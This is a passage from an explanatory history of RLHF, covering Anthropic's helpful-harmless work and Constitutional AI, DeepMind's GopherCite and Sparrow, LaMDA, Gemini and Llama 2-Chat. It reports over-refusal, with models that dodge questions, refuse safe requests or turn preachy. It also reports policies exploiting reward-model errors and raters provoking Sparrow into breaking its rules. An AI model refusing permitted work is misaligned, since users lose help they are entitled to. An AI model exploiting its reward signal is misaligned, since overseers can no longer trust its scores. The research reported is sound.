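Bai and colleagues offer a short explanation. Suppose training moves the policy a small distance $\delta$ from its starting point. The KL divergence is zero at the start and cannot be negative, so it begins at a minimum and grows with the square of the distance. The starting model was never optimised for reward, so the reward can change in direct proportion to the distance:

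$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx c\,\delta^2, \qquad \Delta r \approx a\,\delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta r \approx \frac{a}{\sqrt{c}}\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

This holds only while $\delta$ is small, so the straight line in their results suggests that most of the training stayed close to the starting model. They speculate that in this region RLHF mainly selects among things the model could already do, and that the line might be an upper limit on the reward for a given divergence.

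Later work supports parts of this. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites two other sets of experiments that found square-root scaling, both for reinforcement learning and for choosing the best of several answers. Mroueh proved a square-root upper limit in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), which holds if very high scores are sufficiently rare among the starting model's answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact expression for the gain of the best possible policy under a KL penalty. This gain depends on the sum of the KL divergences from the new policy to the old and from the old to the new.

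### A test for overfitting

A rising reward shows that a policy is improving only if the reward model is accurate. To check this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first model and scored the policies' answers with the second. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the policies had begun to exploit the first model's errors. Larger reward models were more resistant to this, which supports Anthropic's choice of a 52-billion-parameter one.

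The two halves came from the same crowdworkers, so both reward models could make the same mistake without this test detecting it. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for that reason. When crowdworkers judged the weekly models directly, the improvement was real but much smaller than the reward model had predicted. Much of the gap arose because the crowdworkers' new conversations differed from the prompts used in training.

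### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at choosing the less harmful answer, and one trained only on harmlessness data did equally badly at choosing the more helpful answer. Training on both mostly solved this, especially in large models. When the researchers gave errors on the harmlessness data ten times the weight, a reward model with 13 million parameters lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while one with 52 billion lost 1.5%.

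The policies had more trouble, and some early ones recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to how they collected the harmlessness data. Crowdworkers kept choosing the worse reply, so their conversations became steadily more harmful and included few good responses to harmful requests. The policy learned what to avoid, and could easily score well by saying "I can't answer that". The researchers had hoped for a model that acted more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining the problem and trying to change the user's mind. They reduced the evasiveness by using more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning, and advised others to have crowdworkers choose the better reply.

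### Test scores and hired writers

OpenAI's largest model got worse at several standard tests during PPO. Anthropic found this kind of loss, called an alignment tax, only in its smaller models. When the prompt contained no worked examples, its models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on six of seven language tests, all except the trivia test TriviaQA. When the prompt contained some, they did about as well as before. Anthropic got these results without mixing any pretraining text into the training.

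On the common-sense test HellaSwag, OpenAI's score fell with plain PPO, while Anthropic's large models improved. But Anthropic listed the possible answers in its multiple-choice questions, which tends to help large models. Its seven tests also didn't include translation or SQuAD, where OpenAI had recorded its biggest losses. Anthropic's results show that a large model can go through RLHF without a general loss of ability, but OpenAI's model may still have needed OpenAI's remedy.

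Anthropic also applied preference training to models it had fine-tuned to write Python. The larger models got better at programming problems, although adding a prompt with a couple of coding examples helped slightly more than the training did.

To compare its models with people, Anthropic hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations between a user and an assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless model's answers to the writers' answers about 57% of the time, according to the paper's summary (the detailed results give 56%). They preferred the answers of the model trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time, which is odd because they had found that model more helpful than the other in separate tests. Bai and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the result. They considered many of the writers' prompts "softball questions" and thought their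 models were still much less capable than a sophisticated human assistant.

### The public dataset

Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons with the paper and promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later. The two sets together became known as HH-RLHF. OpenAI had withheld the equivalent data for InstructGPT. With Anthropic's data, a rival could now train a reward model for a general assistant without hiring anyone to compare answers.

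Bai and colleagues gave several reasons for releasing their data. They had benefited from public data, including Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, and sharing would let other researchers check and reproduce safety work. They accepted that a language model could do harm in the wrong hands but saw no similar argument against sharing data used to make models safer. They also objected to private companies deciding out of public view how AI systems should behave, and suggested that an independent organisation might produce a better dataset. Because companies sometimes cite user privacy as a reason for secrecy, Bai and colleagues recommended keeping safety data separate from commercial data. They regretted that sharing was not standard practice, "as evidenced by some recent work", but did not identify that work.

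Meta used the dataset for Llama 2-Chat. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 1,000 citations of the dataset and over 200 models trained on it. The paper also examined about 4,200 of the replies labeled less harmful. Only 11.8% were proper refusals or helpful explanations of the danger. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to give a useful answer, for instance by misunderstanding the question, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative.

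They then trained small models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. A version of GPT-2 trained only on the helpfulness data refused almost nothing. A version also trained on the harmlessness data refused 61% of unsafe requests, but also 34% of safe ones. Half of the 100 influential papers they surveyed mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as an unavoidable consequence of safety. Bai and colleagues had expected some conflict to remain but blamed part of it on their own data collection.

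### Constitutional AI

In December 2022, Anthropic replaced the human harmlessness labels with a model's judgements. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote short principles in plain English, which they called a constitution, and had language models apply them. One principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

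The method begins with a model that Anthropic had already trained to be helpful, using RLHF on human comparisons. The researchers gave this model prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, including one from the InstructGPT paper about stealing from a grocery store without getting caught. The model responded with advice to choose a busy time and take small items such as sweets. The researchers then prompted it to criticise this answer in light of a principle and rewrite it accordingly. The first rewrite advised against theft and suggested food banks and assistance programmes.

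Anthropic's researchers repeated the criticism and rewriting four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers and on the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. This is supervised fine-tuning, but a model wrote the examples. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and in large models, rewriting without criticism worked almost as well.

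For the next stage, the fine-tuned model produced two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model read both answers and a principle, then answered a multiple-choice question about which answer was better. The researchers used the probabilities it gave to the two options as training labels, which preserved how close each judgment was. They combined these 182,831 AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a reward model on the mixture. They then ran reinforcement learning with the same settings as in April.

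At any given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers found the new models less harmful than those trained on human harmlessness labels. The new models also rarely dodged sensitive questions. But Anthropic had changed its instructions and now told the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful explanation to an evasive reply when both were equally harmless. The older models had learned from people without that instruction, so the test partly measured them against a standard they had not been trained to meet. With too much training, the new models became preachy or told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

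With *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic arrived at the same sequence of stages as InstructGPT, but with a different source for much of the feedback:

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic, April 2022 | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Imitation of human answers | Context distillation | Imitation of a model's rewritten answers |
| Comparisons for the reward model | Human | Human | Human for helpfulness, AI for harmlessness |
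| Reinforcement learning | PPO with pretraining text mixed in | PPO | PPO, with the April settings |

Bai and colleagues added a supervised stage because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy produces, and a model that seldom gives a thoughtful refusal will take a long time to produce one. Fine-tuning on rewritten answers makes such refusals common from the start. They saw no such need for helpfulness, and trained their helpful models with RLHF directly from a base model. They even dropped context distillation, because it added little compared with reinforcement learning.

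## DeepMind and Google: Sparrow's rules and a different learning algorithm

Three months before Anthropic published Constitutional AI, DeepMind described Sparrow, an assistant trained on written rules, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). People judged whether Sparrow broke the rules, a task that Anthropic would give to a language model. Sparrow answers questions in conversation and can search the web for evidence. The team built it from Chinchilla, a DeepMind base model with 70 billion parameters.

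Sparrow's researchers cite the InstructGPT paper, but they took much of their method from GopherCite, a question-answering system that DeepMind had published six months before Sparrow.

### GopherCite

GopherCite came out in March 2022, the same month as the InstructGPT paper. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, to answer factual questions and back each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. They used supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning.

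Menick and colleagues say that their approach follows Christiano and colleagues (2017), Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020). They do not cite InstructGPT. They took their reinforcement learning set-up from a DeepMind paper of February 2022 on using language models to provoke harmful answers from other language models. They had also repeated the cycle of collecting ratings and retraining six times before publishing, so the project must have begun well before March. DeepMind and OpenAI had therefore developed the same earlier work in parallel, though not in complete isolation. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI, helped supervise GopherCite, and Menick and colleagues discuss WebGPT, a similar OpenAI system from December 2021, which appeared while they were developing their own.

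DeepMind's researchers considered human demonstrations standard but expensive, so they gave Gopher a few examples in a prompt and had it write tens of thousands of answers. Contractors rated these, and about 5,000 good ones became the first training set. Fine-tuning lasted only 60 steps, which taught the model the quotation format without making its answers much less varied. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 33,242 rated pairs.

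Raters then judged whether answers were plausible and whether the quotations supported them. These are the percentages that passed both tests:

| Training | Answers drawn per question | Short factual questions | Questions asking for an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 1 | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| With reinforcement learning | 1 | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised only | 64, best one kept | 80.0 | 57.9 |
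| With reinforcement learning | 64 or 16, best one kept | 74.8 | 66.9 |

Reinforcement learning helped when the model gave a single answer. When the reward model picked from 64 answers to a short question, the supervised model did slightly better than the one trained with reinforcement learning, although the margins of error overlap. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied, which gave the reward model less to choose from. They had also trained the reinforcement learning model more heavily on questions that ask for explanations.

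An answer can be false even when a quotation supports it. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite produced the answer "wings" and a quotation from a page about the company's slogan.

### Twenty-three rules

For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues adapted Anthropic's three aims, replacing "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly. They divided the aims into 23 short rules. Some forbid threats, insults and stereotypes, and others forbid giving medical, legal or financial advice or claiming to have a body or feelings. Four concern helpfulness, such as a rule to stay on topic. Chinchilla rarely produced harmful language unless a user provoked it, so the researchers based the harm rules on published research. They also consulted an in-house legal expert on the rules about professional advice.

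Raters worked on two tasks. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several replies, usually four. Two of the four replies drew on search results, and raters could see the relevant web text beside them. In the other task, DeepMind showed each rater one rule and asked them to try to make the model break it in a new conversation. The rater then recorded whether it had.

All the raters lived in the UK, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. They agreed 67% of the time when choosing among three replies.

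Anthropic had left its crowdworkers to decide what counted as harmful. To find out whether narrow rules worked better, DeepMind collected 1,078 conversations with a prompted version of Chinchilla. In about half, raters tried to make the model break a specific rule, and in the rest they tried to make it break a general rule against harmful statements. Other raters then checked every conversation against all the rules. Their agreement was 0.53 on whether the model had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

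A classifier that judged each rule separately also learned more from the same data. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, it ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier that judged only whether a conversation was safe. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. The general rule was still useful, since at least 19 of 566 conversations targeting it revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered.

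### Separate reward models for preferences and rules

DeepMind used separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas Anthropic had combined them in one. DeepMind's preference reward model learned from about 73,000 comparisons, nearly a third of which came from GopherCite. For the rule reward model, raters produced 14,576 conversations in which they tried to make Sparrow break a rule. This model takes a conversation and the text of a rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow followed the rule, so a single model can handle every rule. The developers can also change the relative weight of the rules without collecting new judgements.

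Sparrow uses both kinds of reward model when it answers a user. It drafts eight replies, four of them based on search results, and shows the one with the highest score:

$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{\bar r}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $r$ is the reply's preference score, $\bar r$ is the average preference score, and $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$. A reply that has an average preference score and certainly follows every rule scores 0.5. Suppose there are 20 rules, and a second reply certainly follows 19 of them but has only a 1% chance of following the last. Its rule term falls to 0.79, but it still wins if its preference score is at least 0.54 above average, which corresponds to raters choosing it over the first reply about 63% of the time. The formula discourages violations, but a reply that almost certainly breaks a rule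 can still win if raters like it enough.

### Imitating approved replies

Sparrow began as Chinchilla with a handwritten prompt containing a sample conversation. The prompt includes refusals, unlike the 14 conversations in Anthropic's. When the user mentions a tingling leg, for example, the assistant recommends asking a doctor.

For supervised fine-tuning, DeepMind trained the model on conversations that raters had judged. The model learned to imitate the replies raters had preferred. It also learned to imitate its own replies from the rule-breaking task if raters had found no violation and rated the conversation at least "good". This method resembles OpenAI's FeedME more than InstructGPT's first stage.

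Glaese and colleagues treated the fine-tuning stage as useful but optional. In some experiments they ran reinforcement learning directly from Chinchilla, but they trained the final Sparrow from the fine-tuned model because it was a better starting point.

### Reinforcement learning through self-play

Sparrow's training created new conversations as it went, whereas Anthropic's policy wrote single replies to prompts from existing conversations. It began with a store of questions from a Reddit forum, parts of human conversations and hostile questions written by Chinchilla. The policy took a conversation from the store and added one message, acting as the user, the assistant or the writer of a search query. If the message was properly formatted and scored above a minimum, the longer conversation went back into the store. Conversations could grow to 12 messages, so the policy was also trained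 on follow-up questions.

Each assistant message earns the reward

$$R = \tilde r_{\text{pref}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde r_{i} - bT - cF$$

where $\tilde r_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference score and $\tilde r_i$ the score for rule $i$, both rescaled so that neither dominates. $T$ is the number of tokens, and the small charge $b$ on each one encourages short replies. $F$ is 1 if the formatting is wrong and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is large. Messages that the policy writes as the user earn only a preference score.

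DeepMind updated the policy with A2C, which Christiano and colleagues had used for Atari games. Like PPO, it relies on each token's advantage $A_t$. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{A2C}} = -\mathbb{E}_t\left[A_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

This is the loss for supervised fine-tuning, with each token weighted by its advantage.

A2C normally makes one update from each batch of answers and then generates new ones, because it has no equivalent of the clip that lets PPO make several updates from the same batch. On the first update, the two methods push the policy in the same direction because the new and old policies are still identical, so PPO's probability ratio $q_t$ is 1 and the clip has no effect. They differ only from the second update onwards. A2C is simpler, but PPO can learn more from each batch, which takes a lot of compute to generate.

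DeepMind restrained the policy in other ways, by capping the size of each gradient (the correction computed from a batch) and applying a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2. OpenAI and Anthropic had used much smaller weights, but the numbers are not directly comparable because DeepMind rescaled its rewards.

Glaese and colleagues probably started with A2C because GopherCite had already used it. They also tried V-MPO, a DeepMind algorithm from 2019, but it needed more computing and did not improve performance significantly. They report no comparison with PPO, so their results cannot show whether A2C or PPO works better for training an assistant.

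### Five models in memory

OpenAI saved memory by using a reward model much smaller than its largest policy. DeepMind's reward models were all versions of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and training used three of them: one for rules, one for all preferences and one for preferences between replies without search evidence. The policy and the reference model brought the total to five models. The value model needed little extra memory because it was a small network attached to the policy.

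To fit all five models in memory, DeepMind left the first 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers unchanged and shared them among the models. Each model had its own version of the last 16 layers. This required 144 layers in total, instead of the 400 needed for five complete copies.

### What Sparrow did better

Raters preferred Sparrow's replies to those of prompted Chinchilla. When Sparrow offered evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. Prompted Chinchilla scored 61% when it always searched, and 71% when the reward models chose the best of eight replies. The supervised model scored 76% with the same selection, within the margin of error of Sparrow's result. On this measure, reinforcement learning had no clear benefit once the reward models were choosing among several replies.

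Some supported answers were wrong, and some of Sparrow's evidence did not support its answers. In one conversation, it gave swimmers' time for 100 metres as 7.88 seconds, but the figure on the web page was a rating out of ten. In a separate check of 100 conversations, the researchers judged about 80% of Sparrow's factual answers true or mostly true.

Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. This test covered 18 of the 23 rules, leaving out the general harm rule and the four on helpfulness. In other experiments, training on preferences alone made raters like the model more but also made it break more rules. Adding the rule reward and hostile questions reduced the violations.

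Sparrow did no worse than prompted Chinchilla on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and better on TruthfulQA. This agrees with Anthropic's results for its large models, though DeepMind's tests did not cover translation either.

### Five stubborn rules and more bias

The training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that search was partly responsible. For example, when a user asked how to sue someone for slapping them, Sparrow found a legal website and explained that they could sue for battery. Many raters who chose between replies had also never worked on the rules, and may have unknowingly picked replies that broke them.

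The researchers also point to a shortage of data, because they had limited raters' exposure to upsetting material. This can't be the whole explanation, since the rule against sexual aggression had the fewest ratings of any rule, only 284, and is not among the five. The rule on medical advice had 1,168.

Rules also work badly against harms that appear only across many answers. A model can avoid offensive statements about women and still rarely name any women when asked about notable scientists. DeepMind measured such biases on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means answers reinforce stereotypes as often as they challenge them. On Winogender, which tests how a model decides whom a pronoun refers to, the score rose from 0.06 before reinforcement learning to 0.10 after.

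The researchers also used BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. For some of these questions, the text gives too little information and the right answer is "I don't know". Accuracy on them fell from 87% to 65%, mainly because the trained model gave that answer less often. Its guesses tended to follow the stereotype. The average bias score on these questions doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of the 11 categories.

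### LaMDA's classifiers

Another group at Google had built a chatbot without reinforcement learning. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, January 2022) describes models with up to 137 billion parameters. Crowdworkers labelled replies as sensible, specific, interesting or unsafe, without comparing them with each other. LaMDA learned both to write replies and to predict these labels.

When it answers a user, LaMDA writes several candidate replies and discards those that it predicts are too likely to be unsafe. It ranks the rest by

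$$3P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

and shows the highest. Google also used the classifiers to reduce 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data to 800,000 good ones, then fine-tuned LaMDA to imitate them. To make it more accurate, crowdworkers looked up the claims in its replies and rewrote them where necessary. LaMDA learned to imitate both their searches and their corrections. After this training, known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made factual claims.

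LaMDA therefore had human demonstrations and learned scores, but used the scores only to select text. Glaese and colleagues note that LaMDA, unlike Sparrow, did not use reinforcement learning.

### From Bard to Gemini

In February 2023, Google announced Bard, its public answer to ChatGPT, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. In the announcement, *An important next step on our AI journey*, Google promised to combine outside feedback with internal testing but did not mention a reward model or reinforcement learning.

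Press reports suggest that Google was collecting data suited to the InstructGPT recipe. According to Search Engine Land, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked employees to spend two to four hours helping to improve Bard, and they received guidelines for rewriting its answers in a polite, neutral tone. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* reports that the people who normally rate Google's search results had to choose the best of several chatbot replies, sometimes in 60 seconds. Rewritten answers are useful for supervised fine-tuning, and choices between replies can train a reward model. However, Google could have used the choices only to test its chatbot, so these reports do not establish that it ran reinforcement learning.

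In May 2023 Google moved Bard to a newer model, PaLM 2. The PaLM 2 technical report is mostly about pretraining and does not explain how Google trained the version used in Bard.

The technical report for the next generation, *Gemini* (2023), is much clearer. Google fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 on examples, then used the resulting models as the starting point for both the reward model and RLHF. This description may be newer than the report's first edition of December 2023, because it refers to "Gemini Apps", and Google still called its assistant Bard then. The report does not name the reinforcement learning algorithm, so Google may have used PPO, A2C or something else. It mentions reward models with multiple objectives. Sparrow had also combined several kinds of reward, and Google had by then merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, but the resemblance alone does not show that Gemini's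 method came from Sparrow.

Google kept these stages in later models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, with more computing power for reinforcement learning and more use of rewards that can be checked automatically.

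## Meta: Llama 2-Chat and the use of rivals' published data

In July 2023, Meta published the kind of detail about assistant training that OpenAI and Google had stopped giving. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and Llama 2-Chat, the assistants Meta trained from them. Llama 2-Chat's training included all three InstructGPT stages, but Meta added PPO only towards the end.

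Meta started late. Thomas Scialom, who led the work, told the podcast Latent Space in 2024 that Meta released Galactica, a language model for science with no assistant training, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Meta's leaders then wanted their own ChatGPT as soon as possible. Scialom said that his team got some intuition from published papers but couldn't learn from them how many demonstrations or comparisons to buy or how often to retrain, so they "had to reinvent the wheel". This is a little unfair to Anthropic, which had published its dataset sizes and weekly retraining schedule, but Anthropic had stopped at about 160,000 comparisons, and Meta had to find out for itself whether many more were worth collecting.

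### Why Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations

For supervised fine-tuning, Meta began with public collections of instructions and answers. OpenAI had found such collections a poor match for what its customers wanted, and Meta found them too uniform and too low in quality for training a conversational assistant. It set aside millions of these examples and hired people to write new ones. Training on a few thousand of the new examples gave notably better results.

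Candidates for annotation work took four tests covering grammar, reading, sensitive topics, and ranking and writing answers. Meta told its annotators to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness when a prompt might lead to a harmful answer. OpenAI's contractors had put helpfulness first when they produced the training data for InstructGPT.

Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations, about twice as many as OpenAI had used. Its researchers had compared human answers with the fine-tuned model's answers on 180 examples. The model's answers were often just as good, so the researchers moved the annotators on to comparing model answers. The paper gives no score for this informal check.

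Touvron and colleagues also argue more generally for training on comparisons of answers. A model trained by imitation is limited by the skill of the best writers, but people can judge which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either. Many of the researchers had preferred supervised training at first, but by the end they credited RLHF with the superior writing of language models. Their evidence is that scores from their own reward model rose from version to version. They did not test what the same effort spent on more demonstrations would have achieved, a comparison that Stiennon and colleagues had also been unable to make.

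### 1.4 million comparisons

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers and chose the better one. The answers came from different versions of the model and different settings of *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. Annotators also recorded how much better their choice was, picking from "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better or unsure". OpenAI had asked its annotators to rank up to nine answers to each prompt, but Meta used pairs, mainly to cover a wider variety of prompts.

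Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch contained 5,561 and the last 249,356, and the total was 1,418,091. Meta asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later. As the models improved, annotators more often found the two answers in a comparison almost equally good.

Like Anthropic, Meta used each new version of its assistant to write answers for the next batch of comparisons. Because the batches kept growing, the last three made up 45% of the comparisons, so the reward models were trained largely on answers from the later, better versions.

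In *Llama 2*, an Interconnects blog post from the day of the release, Lambert first estimated that this data had cost Meta $20 million or more, then lowered the figure to over $8 million. Most university groups could not afford even the lower amount.

### Comparisons from Anthropic and OpenAI

While it waited for its own comparisons, Meta trained its first reward models on data that others had published. It then kept this data in the final mixture:

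| Source | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 122,387 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 43,966 |
| OpenAI, summaries | 176,625 |
| OpenAI, WebGPT | 13,333 |
| Stack Exchange | 1,038,480 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 |
| Meta's own | 1,418,091 |

Meta used about 356,000 comparisons from Anthropic and OpenAI, a quarter as many as it collected itself. The comparisons of summaries are the ones Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020, a larger set than their paper describes.

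Meta kept using the borrowed data, although other models had written the answers in it and Meta's reward models only had to judge answers from Llama 2-Chat. Touvron and colleagues saw no harm from keeping the data. They hoped it would help the reward models cope with unfamiliar answers and make their weaknesses harder for the policy to exploit.

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness data and an equal amount drawn from its safety data and the public datasets. The safety model was trained on Meta's safety data and all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, with helpfulness data making up the remaining 10% of the mixture. Anthropic had let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as harmful, so their judgments had some influence on what Llama 2-Chat treats as safe, though the paper does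 not measure how much.

### Two reward models

Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness because Bai and colleagues had found that the two can conflict. DeepMind had also used separate models for preferences and rules in Sparrow. Each of Meta's reward models began as a copy of a chat model so that it would contain the same knowledge. A reward model with different knowledge might favour invented facts because it could not identify them as false.

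The helpfulness model matched the annotators' choice on 63.2% of Meta's helpfulness test pairs, and the safety model did so on 64.5% of the safety pairs. GPT-4, when asked to pick the better answer, matched their choice on 58.6% and 58.1%. The safety model's match rate ranged from 94.3% on pairs where annotators had called one answer significantly better to 55.3% on pairs where they saw hardly any difference.

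### A margin in the loss

Meta's basic loss for its reward models is, in the paper's words, "consistent with" the one in the InstructGPT paper. Meta added one term to it, a *margin* $m$ that depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.5 and the other 0.5, a gap of 1. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31. A margin of 1 cancels out the gap and raises the loss to 0.69, as if the two answers had scored the same. To bring the loss back to 0.31, the reward model has to widen the gap to 2. The margin therefore trains the reward model to give very different scores to answers that people found very different.

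Touvron and colleagues tried two sets of margins. From the strongest preference to the weakest, the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. These are the percentages of helpfulness test pairs that the reward model judged correctly:

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
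| Small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The average gain was at most half a percentage point. The margins also pushed scores towards the extremes, which worried the researchers because PPO can be sensitive to changes in the spread of rewards.

An extra loss term made more difference. Meta used it to train the safety reward model to distinguish answers that annotators had labelled safe from those they had labelled unsafe. The share of unsafe answers that the model caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

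### Combining the two scores

PPO needs a single reward for each answer. Meta's researchers tagged prompts that might provoke unsafe answers, and chose between the two scores by a simple rule:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1.

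One example in the paper is a question about how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up, with an answer that lists the steps. The answer scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. The reward is 0.21 if the prompt has a tag. Otherwise it is 0.98, because the safety score is above the threshold.

Meta then applies $\log(R_c/(1-R_c))$, the inverse of $\sigma$, to the chosen score. This turns 0.98 into 3.89 and 0.21 into −1.32. Finally, it rescales the results to balance them with the KL penalty, and subtracts the penalty. The tag alone can therefore determine whether PPO encourages or discourages this answer.

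Meta needed the tags because the threshold missed many unsafe answers. On its safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low. Sparrow's training had added preference and rule scores together, so raters' approval could make up for a broken rule. Under Meta's rule, helpfulness is ignored whenever the safety score applies.

### Rejection sampling first, PPO later

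Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with RLHF, named RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until the fourth, it used only rejection sampling, fine-tuning the model on the answers that the reward model scored highest. After that, it used rejection sampling first and then applied PPO to the resulting model.

Anthropic had used the method to choose replies for its crowdworkers to compare. Meta's version is closer to OpenAI's FeedME, except that a reward model chooses the answers instead of people.

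The method works because a model's answers vary in quality. If a model writes ten independent answers to a prompt, there is a 65% chance that at least one is in the top tenth of what the model would normally produce. Drawing more answers raises the best score but not the typical one. Higher temperatures also help by making the answers more varied. When the researchers drew 10 to 100 answers from a version already trained with RLHF, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3.

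PPO generates one answer per prompt and updates the model as it goes, so later answers come from an improved model. In rejection sampling, all the answers in a round come from the model as it stood at the start of that round. Touvron and colleagues note that repeating the rounds makes this difference less important.

Meta trained the third version of Llama 2-Chat only on answers from the second, and the model became worse at writing rhyming poems. The researchers then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. They write that this solved the problem, but they give no figures.

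Meta sampled answers only from the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller models on the best of those answers, so at this stage they were learning to imitate a larger model. The researchers left the effects of this for later study.

For PPO, Meta followed Stiennon and colleagues' method. It used a clip ratio of 0.2, the same as OpenAI and Anthropic, and KL penalty weights of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Its objective left out the pretraining text that OpenAI had mixed in to protect test scores. PPO ran for 200 to 400 rounds. Each round took about 330 seconds on the largest model, so a full run on that model took roughly 18 to 37 hours.

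PPO seems to have added only a little. Meta's reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety by the third version, which had used no PPO. Interconnects describes PPO's effect in the chart of later versions as "a small nudge". However, Meta's reward models may overrate the policies trained against them, and PPO came last, when there was less left to gain. The results therefore don't show that rejection sampling is the better method, only that a developer could come close to Llama 2-Chat's performance without PPO.

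### Ghost Attention

Early versions of Llama 2-Chat followed standing instructions, such as a request to act as Napoleon, for only a few messages. Meta addressed this with *Ghost Attention*, a method adapted from Anthropic's context distillation.

The researchers took conversations and attached an instruction, such as "act as Napoleon", to every user message. The latest model then wrote a reply, following the instruction it had just read. For training, they deleted the instruction from every message except the first, and the model learned to give the same reply without the repeated reminders. Only the final reply counted towards the loss, because the earlier ones might not fit the instruction.

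Context distillation removes the guiding prompt completely, whereas Ghost Attention keeps it once and removes the repeats. To test the result, people gave the model a hobby or the identity of a public figure in the first message and asked about it later:

| Turn of the conversation | Correct without Ghost Attention | Correct with Ghost Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% |
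| 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

The training had included hobbies and public figures, so this did not test unfamiliar instructions. The paper does show the model keeping to some instructions it had not trained on, such as always answering in haiku, but only in individual examples.

Meta also used ordinary context distillation for safety. It put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a hostile prompt, then trained the model to give the resulting answer to the prompt alone. The method sometimes made good answers vaguer, so Meta kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original. Safety training still led Llama 2-Chat to refuse some harmless requests.

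### Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT

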